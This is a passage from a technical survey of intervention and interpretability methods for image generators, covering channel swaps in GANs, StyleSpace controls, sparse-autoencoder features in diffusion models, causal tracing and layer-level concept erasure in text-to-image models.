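Other researchers have changed the path of the intervention. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a language model whose predictions for the next number follow a normal distribution. Pushing the activations in a straight line from those for a centre of 300 towards those for 700 can move the centre to 500, but the distribution becomes much too wide, because the natural activations lie on a curve and the line leaves it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead fits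 a map from a few coordinates to the curved surface of natural activations. It changes the coordinates and maps them back to activations, so the altered state always lies on the fitted surface.

The first half of an image generator, h, maps any latent vector to a state in R, the set of states the generator can reach by itself. Changing the latent vector therefore never takes the state outside R, but it usually changes all the channels at once, which defeats the purpose of intervening on a chosen group. When two channels are closely tied, an experimenter has to give up either changing them separately or the guarantee that the state is reachable.

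### What the FID of the hybrids can and cannot show

For BEGAN, the higher-resolution face generator, Besserve and colleagues compared sets of 10,000 hybrids with real and generated pictures. They divided every FID by the FID between real and ordinary generated pictures, so ordinary generated pictures score 1 against real ones.

| Set of pictures | Distance from real pictures | Distance from ordinary generated pictures |
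|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated pictures | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrids, channel group 1 | 1.022 | 0.036 |
| Hybrids, channel group 2 | 1.143 | 0.093 |
| Hybrids, channel group 3 | 1.158 | 0.097 |

The hybrid images are between 2% and 16% further from real photographs than the generator's usual output. This is good evidence that swapping activations generally doesn't ruin the images. The scores are relative, so they don't measure how realistic the usual output is.

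The distance from ordinary generated pictures is more relevant to faithfulness, since a faithful hybrid has to resemble the generator's own output, whether or not that output is realistic. This distance is small for all three groups. But a swap that changed nothing would give a distance of 0, so a small distance can result from either a weak intervention or a faithful one. Interpreting it therefore also requires knowing how large a change the swap caused.

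FID also can't distinguish severe damage to a few hybrids from a slight change in all of them. Suppose a single number describes each picture, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary output. If 5% of the hybrids are badly damaged, which shifts their values by 3, the mean of the whole set becomes 0.15 and its standard deviation about 1.195. The FID is then 0.15² + 0.195², or about 0.06. If every hybrid is instead shifted by 0.25, the FID is 0.25², which is also about 0.06. A researcher drawing a conclusion from a particular hybrid therefore can't tell from the FID whether that hybrid is damaged.

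*DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for interventions on text-to-image models, still uses FID and LPIPS to measure deviation from the unaltered output, along with a CLIP score for the match with the prompt. Neither FID nor LPIPS can replace a search for a latent vector or a check on the activations, because an ordinary picture of something else may deviate more from the unaltered output than a defect that the generator would never produce by itself.

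### Leaving the reachable set on purpose

If a generator never puts teddy bears in trees by itself, a hybrid image of a teddy bear in a tree is unfaithful by definition. Besserve and colleagues hoped to make this kind of image with BigGAN. They list new combinations of object and setting among the benefits of a modular generator, and compare the ability to create them to the way people understand "like an elephant in a china shop" without having seen one there. In their account, an unfaithful intervention may produce an artefact or a sensible picture of something new.

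For such a purpose, leaving R is a success if the picture makes sense. But the hybrid is weak evidence about how the generator composes its usual pictures, because it may depend on pathways that the generator doesn't use for them.

Faithfulness can't tell a good new picture from a bad one, so a different standard is needed. In their 2020 paper on extrapolation, Besserve and colleagues ask whether the altered generator behaves as the real process would if one of its mechanisms changed. Their toy generator of eyes meets this standard only if it places the eyes in one step and draws them in another. To test for such separation, they compute a ratio from the strength p₁ of the placing step and the strength p₂ of the drawing step at each spatial frequency:

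ρ = mean(p₁ · p₂) / (mean(p₁) · mean(p₂)).

If the steps are unrelated, as with p₁ = (1, 3, 1, 3) and p₂ = (1, 1, 3, 3), the ratio is 4/(2 · 2) = 1. If training has made the steps alike, so that both equal (1, 3, 1, 3), the ratio rises to 5/4.

In the face VAE, the ratio clustered near 1 for the generator's layers but varied much more for the encoder's. This fits the idea that image generation separates into independent steps. But the ratio describes filters and activation maps, and a network with a value near 1 can still produce a poor image when a particular swap takes it outside its usual range.

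## Is a single channel the right thing to intervene on?

Every ablation, insertion or swap requires choosing which activations to overwrite. Channels are the obvious choice because the architecture already separates them, but training does not make each channel represent a single concept. Channel 314 of the kitchen generator, the window channel mentioned earlier, predicts large windows with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but Bau and colleagues found large windows in kitchens where it is inactive.

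Most concepts in that layer match several channels, and many channels match only part of a concept. Of the 67 channels with a clear match, 41 match parts of objects and only 19 match whole objects. A channel that matches the lower half of an oven is unlikely to control ovens by itself.

The simplest remedy is to intervene on groups of channels, as Bau and colleagues did with their 20 tree channels and Besserve and colleagues did with clusters of influence maps. A group can capture a concept that is spread across several channels, but grouping doesn't help when one channel contributes to several concepts, because ablating that channel to target one concept also affects the others.

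### One number per channel in StyleGAN2

Some generators have single channels that work surprisingly well as controls. StyleGAN2 turns its latent vector into a vector of 512 numbers, called w, and from w it computes a style parameter for each channel. This parameter scales the channel's activation map, so changing it strengthens or weakens that channel across the whole picture. A generator that makes 1024 by 1024 pixel faces has 6,048 style parameters for the channels that build the image, and 3,040 more for the small layers that convert channels into colours.

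Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, looked for style parameters that affect only one region, such as the hair or mouth. For each generated image, they compute the gradient of the picture with respect to every style parameter, which gives a map of where a small change in that parameter would alter the image. A segmentation network marks the regions. The score for a parameter u and a region c is

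overlap = |G_u ∩ M_c| / |M_c|²,

where M_c is the set of positions in the region and G_u contains the same number of positions, those with the largest gradients. Squaring the size of the region favours small ones. If hair covers 200 positions and the mouth 20, a parameter that hits three quarters of the hair scores 150/200² = 0.00375, while one that hits three quarters of the mouth scores 15/20² = 0.0375.

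Wu and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 images. They counted a channel as local if the same region scored highest in most images and no other region scored highest more than half as often.

| Generator | Local channels | Channels tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,871 | 6,048 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 913 | 5,952 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 421 | 5,376 | 7.8% |

More than two thirds of the channels in the face generator failed the test for locality, and clothes and hair account for more than half of those that passed. None of the 3,040 colour parameters had a local effect. Wu and colleagues turned the ten most local channels for each facial region up and down and judged, subjectively, that between four and ten per region controlled something meaningful, such as the visibility of an ear or the presence of an earring.

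#### Finding the channel for grey hair

To find a channel for a chosen attribute, Wu and colleagues collect images that have it and compare their style parameters with those of the generator's whole output. They express each parameter as a number of standard deviations from its overall mean, then rank channels by

θ = |mean over the examples| / standard deviation over the examples.

A channel ranks highly if its value is unusual in nearly all the examples. If grey-haired faces have an average of 2 with a spread of 0.5 on one channel, θ is 4. On another channel with the same average but a spread of 2, θ is 1.

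This ranking is correlational, so the researchers then changed each attribute's 30 top-ranked channels and looked at the results. For 16 of 26 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute without visibly changing others. The top-ranked channel did this for 14 of those 16. Grey hair had one such channel and bangs had eight, each for a different hairstyle. The other ten attributes, including "young" and "high cheekbones", had none. However, Wu and colleagues found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, which suggests that the generator controls the visible signs of age separately rather than through a single control for age.

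Channel 479 in layer 12 ranked first for both black and blond hair. These attributes are near opposites, so the channel plausibly controls the lightness of hair, and turning it one way gives black and the other way blond. Three other channels appear in the lists for both bangs and receding hairlines, which are also near opposites. Even where single channels work well, a person's list of attributes need not divide up faces the way the generator does.

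#### Transferring a nose

Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020), in *Editing in Style*, use groups of style parameters to move one part of a face or room from a donor image to a recipient. They cluster the positions of a 32 by 32 layer by their activations across all channels, and find that the clusters correspond to parts such as eyes, mouths or pillows. They then measure how much of each channel's squared activation falls within the chosen part. A channel with 90% of it in the eyes gets a score of 0.9 for eyes and counts 0.1 towards a budget for effects elsewhere. Starting with the highest score, they add channels until the budget runs out, then replace the recipient's style parameters:

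new value = recipient + q · (donor − recipient),

where q is 1 for the selected channels and 0 for those left out, with a fraction possible for the last channel.

On average over 50,000 faces, swapping the eyes or mouth changed little outside those parts, but swapping the nose subtly changed the rest of the face. FID rose from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms. Pasting activations directly into the region also gave an FID of 5.4 for faces, although Collins and colleagues show visibly misaligned examples, so FID again fails to distinguish good hybrids from bad ones.

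### Directions that mix channels

An intervention can also change many channels together in fixed proportions. These proportions define a direction in the space of activations or latent vectors. For instance, the direction (2, −1) raises one channel by 2 whenever it lowers another by 1. GANSpace, one of the methods Wu and colleagues compared with theirs, looks for the directions in which a generator's values vary most. InterFaceGAN looks for a direction that separates images with an attribute from images without it, and needs more than 10,000 examples of each.

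Wu and colleagues used each method to change gender, grey hair and lipstick by the same amount, as measured by a classifier, and recorded how much the classifier scores for other attributes changed. Single channels caused the smallest side effects for all three. But the comparison only covers attributes that a single channel can control, so it can't show whether directions would work better for the ten attributes with no such channel.

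Changing one style parameter at a time can also create combinations that the generator never produces by itself. All 9,088 parameters depend on the 512 numbers in w, which rules out most combinations. When Wu and colleagues fitted real photographs by adjusting every style parameter freely, they got the most accurate reconstructions, but later edits to those reconstructions produced the worst artefacts.

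### More features than channels

Why would a generator mix its concepts across channels at all? One explanation is superposition: a layer can represent more features than it has channels if it gives each feature a direction instead of a channel. Suppose a layer has two channels, A and B, and needs to represent three features:

tree = (1, 0), door = (−0.6, 0.8), window = (−0.6, −0.8).

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying A and B by the two numbers in the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative sum with zero.

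| Picture | (A, B) | Tree | Door | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Door | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Window | (−0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Door, with B ablated | (−0.6, 0) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Window, with B ablated | (−0.6, 0) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The layer represents each feature perfectly when only one is present. Ablating channel B damages both doors and windows, so that the next layer can't distinguish them. Ablating channel A would erase the tree and weaken doors and windows. Subtracting the door's direction removes the door alone, which ablating any combination of channels can't do.

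Superposition works best when few features occur together. For example, a picture with both a tree and a door has the state (0.4, 0.8), and the next layer reads 0.4 for each instead of 1. With more channels, there is room for many directions that barely interfere. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler et al., 2024) cites a mathematical result that d channels have room for at least exp(dε²/8) directions of length 1 whose dot products with each other are no larger than ε. For 1,280 channels and an ε of 0.3, this comes to about 1.8 million directions in principle. How many a trained generator uses is an empirical question.

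### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such directions from recorded activations. It re-expresses an activation vector x as a sum of a few feature vectors from a long learned list:

s = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (x − b))), x̂ = W_dec s + b.

The encoder subtracts a learned constant b and computes one score per feature. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. The decoder then multiplies each remaining score by that feature's vector, a column of W_dec, and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Since only k features can contribute, training favors vectors that each account for something that recurs in the data. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses *BatchTopK*, which keeps the largest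 scores across a whole batch, so some positions can use more features than others.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the tree, door and window vectors above, uses them for both encoding and decoding, and has b = 0. For the door picture, the scores are −0.6, 1 and −0.28. Only the door's score is positive, so the decoder returns (−0.6, 0.8) exactly. For the picture with a tree and a door, the positive scores are 0.4 for the tree and 0.4 for the door, and the decoder returns (0.16, 0.32) instead of (0.4, 0.8). The right features are active, but their scores are too low.

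Surkov and colleagues trained autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that needs only one to four steps. They ran 1.5 million prompts and recorded what each of four transformer blocks added to the activations at every position of a 16 by 16 grid. This gave 384 million vectors per block, from which each autoencoder learned 5,120 features.

To turn a feature on, they add a multiple of its vector f to the original activations at chosen positions:

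x′ = x + α · f.

They don't pass x through the autoencoder first, because its reconstruction error would change the picture too. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) takes the same approach with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its autoencoders explained between 36.6% and 65.3% of the variance in activations computed with a prompt, depending on the block, the denoising step and k. Adding a vector to the original activations preserves the unexplained part. But that part may also contain information about a door, so removing every door feature may not remove the door.

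At each step, many diffusion models run the denoising network both with and without the prompt and amplify the difference between the two outputs. Surkov and colleagues found that a feature for tiger texture had no visible effect when they added it to both runs, because much of it cancelled out. It worked when they added it only to the run with the prompt, and worked best when they also subtracted it from the run without the prompt.

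### Do the features change the picture?

Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o, a vision-language model, describe each feature of one block from the images in which it was most active. They then generated images from an empty prompt with all other features in that block turned off. The average CLIP similarity between these images and the feature's description was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the images GPT-4o had described and 0.12 for random images. Since GPT-4o had not seen the intervention images, this is good evidence that many features cause the image content that appears when they are active. The result covers only one block because the researchers had no satisfactory descriptions for the other three.

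Tinaz and colleagues asked when during denoising an intervention works. They trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 steps, and labelled each feature with the objects that appear where it is active. To move an object, they strengthened its features in one quarter of the picture and weakened them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a feature for cartoons, beaches or paintings at every position.

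| Stage of denoising | Object in the intended quarter | CLIP similarity to the style rises | LPIPS distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

By chance, the object would land in the intended quarter 25% of the time. The results suggest that the model settles the layout early and can still change style in the middle stage, while late interventions alter only fine texture. The percentages overstate the evidence for style, because any rise in similarity counts as a success, however small, and an arbitrary change might produce one about half of the time. But the average rise was also three times as large in the middle stage as in the others.

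The stages also differ in intervention strength and in the features used, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of timing. For layout, Tinaz and colleagues set the strength to 4,000 early on, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. These settings multiply activations whose size changes over time, so the 10 to 1 ratio may overstate the difference, but testing the same range of strengths at each stage would be fairer. For style, they did vary the strength, and the early and final interventions still failed. The features differ because each autoencoder learns its own, and the researchers matched them across stages by the similarity of their labels.

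*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one autoencoder for all attention blocks and denoising steps of a U-Net, so researchers can follow the same feature over time. It erases objects, nudity and styles using one localised set of features, but traces of the erased concept can remain, or another concept can take its place. Related concepts also share features, and styles span many features. *CASL* (2026) uses labels to learn a linear combination of sparse features for each human-defined concept, then tests the combination by intervention.

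Sparse autoencoder features don't correspond one-to-one with concepts. Tinaz and colleagues often found several features active on the same object, and to move a dog they had to change every feature with "dog" among its labels. They also found features active only in a certain corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. They suspect that the autoencoder uses these to reduce its reconstruction error when it can't find enough meaningful features. If so, these features would be products of the autoencoder rather than concepts in the generator.

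### Are they better than simpler methods?

A sparse autoencoder is worth training only if its features improve on components that are already available. Surkov and colleagues measured the similarity between the images that most activate a feature in one block of SDXL Turbo, on a scale where 1 means that CLIP gives the images identical vectors.

| Images compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same sparse feature | 0.76 |
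| Same direction from principal component analysis (first 50) | 0.66 |
| Same neuron | 0.65 |
| Random images | 0.57 |
| Same prompt | 0.89 |

Neurons here are individual values inside the block's fully connected layers, and principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation. The sparse features are clearly more specific than either neurons or principal components. In the other three blocks, they scored 0.03 to 0.07 higher than neurons.

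To compare interventions, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same phrase with "pig". They used a segmentation network to find the animal in each picture, then took the features that differed most between the two animals and transferred them from the pig to the bunny. A good method makes the result fit the pig prompt better, as measured by CLIP, while changing the rest of the image little, as measured by LPIPS. They tested nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 pairs for each.

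For the same LPIPS distance from the original, sparse features matched the new prompt better than neurons did in every category except deleting objects. In one failed deletion, the object moved elsewhere. Sparse features also outperformed a much simpler method, which adds all the donor's activations within the object's outline and subtracts the recipient's. But this method was also highly effective, and transferring more sparse features approaches the same result, apart from reconstruction error. The advantage of sparse features is that a researcher can transfer only some of the differences between two images.

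### A direction that works for the wrong reason

A researcher who can choose any direction can also find one that produces the right effect through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Take a toy network with three channels, where A and C both copy the input, B is always zero, and the output is 2B + C. The recipient has input 1 and the donor has input 3. To swap along a direction v of length 1, we replace only the part of the recipient's state that lies along v:

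new state = recipient + v · (v · (donor − recipient)).

| What we swap | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal mixture of A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In ordinary operation, only C carries the input to the output, because A has no effect on the output and B, which would affect it, stays at zero. Swapping along the mixture of A and B still gives exactly the donor's output, because A differs between the two runs and, through that difference, the swap moves B away from zero.

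Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection in 2023 against methods that train a direction so that swapping it gives a chosen result. As Grant and colleagues summarise it, a part of the activations that later layers don't use can interact with a dormant part, which doesn't vary across ordinary inputs but can affect the output. One safeguard is to drop the unused part of the direction and swap again. In the toy network this leaves only B, and the effect disappears.

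In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that sensible explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. For example, the safeguard can reject a correct explanation of addition. Suppose A copies the first input, B copies the second, and the output is A + B. The recipient is (1, 3) and the donor is (3, 1), so both outputs are 4. Swapping A gives (3, 3) and an output of 6, which is correct for those inputs. But the output depends only on the sum, so the safeguard would swap only the part of A's direction that changes the sum. The two sums are equal, so this swap does nothing, and A looks like an illusion although it carries the first input.

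Looking at more inputs separates the two cases, because the sum in the addition network varies across inputs, whereas B in the first network is zero for all of them. An experimenter can check an image generator the same way, by measuring how much activations vary across ordinary runs along the part of a direction that later layers respond to, and comparing this with the size of the intervention. Directions from a sparse autoencoder should be less prone to the illusion than directions trained to change the output, because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct ordinary activations. That protection weakens when an experimenter multiplies a feature far beyond its usual range. Tinaz and colleagues needed a large multiple to move objects reliably, and suggest that at smaller multiples, information gets around the intervention through the U-Net's direct connections and the run without a prompt.

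## Which parts of text-to-image diffusion models respond to interventions, and does editing those parts work?

Unlike an intervention on a GAN, an intervention on a diffusion model has to specify a denoising step as well as a layer. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 70 layers, so with 50 denoising steps there are 3,500 combinations of layer and step, not counting the choice of channels or positions. Sixteen of the 70 layers are cross-attention layers, which take the prompt as input at every step.

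Content can therefore enter the image through many layers and at many steps. If we hide the word "dog" from one cross-attention layer, the other 15 still supply it. A half-formed dog erased at step 10 can reappear during the remaining 40 steps. This is why most of the experiments below intervene at every step, or throughout the early ones.

*DreamReader* supports interventions on the U-Net, the text encoder, the partly denoised image and the decoder that turns it into pixels. Earlier tools mostly dealt with one of these at a time. Diffusion Lens, for example, examines the text encoder, and Patch Explorer manipulates single cross-attention heads. *DreamReader* offers image generation researchers something similar to the shared libraries used in language model research, which let researchers apply the same method to different models. It doesn't yet support newer FLUX-type models.

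In one of its demonstrations, the best place to intervene depended on the prompt. Its developers used about 1,000 prompts to train a small change to SDXL Turbo's cross-attention activations that adds spectacles to a picture. They trained it separately for the first half, the middle and the second half of the U-Net. The change worked in the first half for the lion Simba, but worked best in the second half for the pirate Jack Sparrow. Two characters are too few to establish where the model generally controls spectacles.

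### Corrupting the prompt and restoring one layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing from research on language models. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model generates the picture normally, and the researchers record the activations.
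2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent "Van Gogh" at the input of the text encoder. The picture loses the style.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one layer's activations with those from the clean run, at every denoising step.

If the style comes back, the restored layer can carry it even though the rest of the network has received a corrupted prompt. Basu and colleagues measure the effect with CLIP, the text-image similarity score:

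effect = |CLIP(restored picture, prompt) − CLIP(corrupted picture, prompt)|

All layers tested on a prompt share the same corrupted picture, so the researchers compare layers by the first term alone. This works within one attribute, but the scores aren't comparable across attributes. For example, a corrupted picture of a dog on a beach may still match its prompt fairly well because of the beach.

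A layer counts as causal if its average score exceeds a threshold. People looked at restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute and marked the layers that brought the content back. Basu and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest average score among the layers that worked for all ten prompts. They then tested every layer on a larger set of prompts. They left out viewpoint and the number of objects because the unaltered model often gets these wrong.

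| Attribute | Prompts | One of the layers that restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 168 | A convolutional block in the first half of the U-Net |
| Style | 560 | The first self-attention layer |
| Colour | 560 | A feed-forward layer in the first half |
| Action | 56 | The cross-attention layer in the middle |

Each attribute had several causal layers spread across the U-Net, with more in its second half. Some layers were specific to certain attributes. For example, the first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers restored little, which surprised the researchers because the prompt enters the U-Net through them.

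#### Does the layer store the style?

Basu and colleagues describe causal layers as places where the model stores knowledge, but the result for style shows why this may be wrong. The first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so in each step it runs before the prompt has been applied. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, the layer's activations are identical in both runs at the first step, and restoring them there changes nothing.

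The effect must come from later steps. By then, the clean run's partly finished picture has begun to look like a Van Gogh, and the layer's activations reflect that picture. Copying them into the corrupted run transfers information about the picture, so the effect can occur even if the layer's weights contain nothing about Van Gogh.

In another experiment that fits this reading, Basu and colleagues replaced the entire prompt with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring a convolutional block that is causal for objects still brought the objects back. The block's clean activations evidently contained enough information about the object for the later layers to generate it without a prompt. This is useful for copying content between images, but it doesn't show which weights to change to stop the model from generating the object.

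### One layer in the text encoder

The result for the text encoder was much simpler. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text half of CLIP, which has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Of these 24 layers, only the first self-attention layer restored the content, and only at the last word of the corrupted phrase ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). This held for all four attributes. The result was the same for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

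Basu and colleagues built an editing method on this, DiffQuickFix. It changes one weight matrix, W, which produces the output of that self-attention layer. To remove Van Gogh's style, the researchers pair "Van Gogh" with a neutral phrase such as "painting". Let k be the vector that W receives for the original phrase and v the output that the old matrix W′ gives for the neutral one. The new matrix minimises

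Σ‖Wk − v‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²,

where the sum runs over all the pairs. The first term makes the old phrase produce the neutral output, and the second keeps the matrix close to what it was. The solution is a formula, so no training is necessary:

W = (λW′ + Σvkᵀ)(λI + Σkkᵀ)⁻¹.

With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose W′ = 1, k = 2 and v = 0.5. The old output for "Van Gogh" is 2 and the target is 0.5. Setting λ = 1 gives W = (1 + 1)/(1 + 4) = 0.4 and an output of 0.8. Setting λ = 0.1 gives W ≈ 0.27 and an output of about 0.54. This is closer to the target, but the larger change to W also affects other phrases more.

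An edit takes less than a second, about a thousand times faster than the fine-tuning methods of the time. It lowered the CLIP scores for the removed concepts about as much as those methods did. When Basu and colleagues removed the styles of 50 artists at once, the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. The method can also update facts, such as who the British monarch is. Similarity to the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and similarity to the correct one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

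The edit mostly changes the link between a name and its content. After Basu and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced it, because the prompt shares no words with his name. After they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in pictures of Paris. They acknowledge that the U-Net keeps the concept and that a carefully optimised prompt might still bring it out. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to be sure that a model can't imitate an artist.

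### Where tracing stopped working

A year later, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tracing on newer models. In SD-XL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, about 5% of the U-Net's layers were causal. In DeepFloyd, no U-Net layer had a strong effect. The single causal layer in the text encoder was missing from both.

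The researchers conclude that a model has a single causal layer only when its only text encoder is a single CLIP encoder. SD-XL uses two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5 instead. This conclusion fits the models they tested, but SD-XL and DeepFloyd are the only ones that don't rely on a single CLIP encoder, and they also differ from the rest in other ways.

Another possible explanation for SD-XL is that each encoder has its own causal layer. If both encoders receive the corrupted phrase, restoring a layer in one leaves the other corrupted, so tracing one layer at a time would miss both causal layers. Restoring the first self-attention layer of both encoders together would test this.

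### Changing the prompt in a few layers

Because tracing no longer found a place to edit, the 2024 paper introduced another intervention, LocoGen, which gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For instance, two layers receive "a house in the style of a painting" while the other 14 receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If Van Gogh's style disappears, those two layers control it.

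Basu and colleagues look for the smallest group of layers that works, and consider only adjacent layers to keep the search short. SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers can form about 12.1 million groups of five, but only 66 of these consist of adjacent layers. The search therefore can't find a pair of layers that work in combination but sit at opposite ends of the network.

This table gives the number of the first layer in the group that had the most effect:

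| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |

The groups contained between two and five layers. OpenJourney has the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 1.5 but was fine-tuned on pictures from another generator, Midjourney. Its control points are the same, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't move them much. In DeepFloyd, the layer that responded depended on the prompt. It was layer 6 for the British monarch, layer 12 for the president of the United States and for Van Gogh's style, and layer 16 for Monet's style.

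Cross-attention layers matter a lot here even though tracing had found most of them unimportant. The two methods can disagree because tracing restores one layer at a time, while LocoGen changes the prompt given to several layers at once. Suppose a picture gets Van Gogh's style only if layers 8 and 9 both receive his name. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run doesn't bring back the style, since the other is still corrupted, so tracing finds neither. Giving both a neutral prompt removes the style, so LocoGen finds the pair.

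Five people then rated how much the attribute had changed in 132 pairs of pictures, made with and without the changed prompt. Basu and colleagues report that 92.58% of the ratings confirmed an effect, but this includes every rating above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, so even a slight change counted. With a stricter cutoff of 4, the intervention succeeded in 86.7% of ratings for facts, 62.2% for objects and 37.5% for style. The groups of layers clearly influence style, but often they don't control all of it.

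#### Editing the layers it finds

The matching editing method, LocoEdit, changes the matrices that compute keys and values in the selected layers. It solves almost the same least-squares problem as DiffQuickFix to make the original prompt produce the keys and values of the neutral prompt. LocoEdit removed styles, altered trademarked characters and updated facts in all four models in the table. For style edits, the CLIP score fell more in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney than in the other two models.

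On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit was about as good as DiffQuickFix at editing style, better at editing facts and slightly worse at editing objects. Basu and colleagues also tested the edited models on 320 unrelated prompts. The CLIP score (multiplied by 100) was 30.04 before editing. After a style edit, it was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with DiffQuickFix, so LocoEdit, which edits the U-Net, did slightly less damage to the model's output on unrelated prompts.

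A concept can also occupy only part of a layer. In the selected layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues ranked the 1,280 key and value activations by how much they differed between prompts with and without an artist's name. Setting the top 50 or 100 to zero weakened the style. Zeroing more of them removed more of the style but also lowered image quality, presumably because some of them carry other information.

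In DeepFloyd, LocoEdit failed, although changing the prompt at the same layers had worked. LocoEdit changes only how those layers treat the last word of a phrase. In CLIP's text encoder, each word can draw information only from the words before it, so the last word collects the meaning of the phrase. DeepFloyd instead uses T5, which lets information flow in both directions, so the words around the phrase also carry part of its meaning. The edit therefore changed too little of what the layers receive, even though those layers control the content.

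### Locating content in diffusion transformers

These studies examined U-Nets, which transformers have since largely replaced. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for similar control points in three transformer models: PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX. Instead of testing every group of layers, they first rank the blocks by how much the relevant words add to the image tokens. For image token i and word j, the contribution of a block is

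‖Σ_h a_h · v_h W_h‖,

where the sum runs over the attention heads h, a_h is the attention weight from the image token to the word, v_h is the word's value vector and W_h is the head's output matrix. A word can get a lot of attention and still contribute little if its value vector is small, or if the heads' contributions cancel.

A large contribution doesn't guarantee that later blocks use what was added, so Zarei and colleagues test the ranking with an intervention. They give the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, for example replacing "the Batman" with "a character", and check whether Batman disappears. FLUX updates its text tokens from block to block, so they can't insert a neutral prompt halfway through. Instead, they run the model on both prompts and copy the text tokens from the neutral run into the chosen blocks of the original run.

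SANA concentrated content in a narrow set of blocks, whereas PixArt-α spread it more widely. In PixArt-α, the number of blocks needed to remove an artist's style varied so much that an average can be a poor guide to any one artist. Using neutral prompts in the four highest-ranked blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso typically required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about 12.

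In FLUX, the intervention removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities more easily than it removed animals. Zarei and colleagues suggest that the model encodes animals more diffusely. The neutral prompts may also contribute, because a picture of "an animal" is more likely to show a black panther by chance than a picture of "a character" is to show Batman. The score for animals may therefore be unable to fall as far.

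*Stable Flow* (Avrahami and colleagues, 2025) studies flow-based diffusion transformers. According to *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *Stable Flow* identifies "vital" layers and edits images by injecting features only into those layers, without training.

#### Stereotypes in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

Chen and colleagues wanted to know where a model decides whether a picture of, say, a nurse shows a woman or a man. They generate two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differ only in gender or race. Then they copy the activations of the image tokens at one layer from one run into the other during the early part of denoising. The layer's score is

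1 − LPIPS(altered picture, donor picture),

so it is high if the altered picture looks like the donor's.

In FLUX.1-dev, the scores peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. In Stable Diffusion 3, the peaks were less distinct, and the researchers selected layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. They call these layers hubs. A weakness of the score is that LPIPS compares whole pictures, so it is also affected when a layer copies the donor's pose or background. Using the same noise for both runs reduces differences in pose and background but doesn't eliminate them.

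To reduce stereotypes, Chen and colleagues add a learned vector to the image tokens at the hubs during the early steps, then rescale the result to its original length. They measure fairness by comparing the share pᵢ of each of k groups with an equal share:

F = 1 − Σ|pᵢ − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k)).

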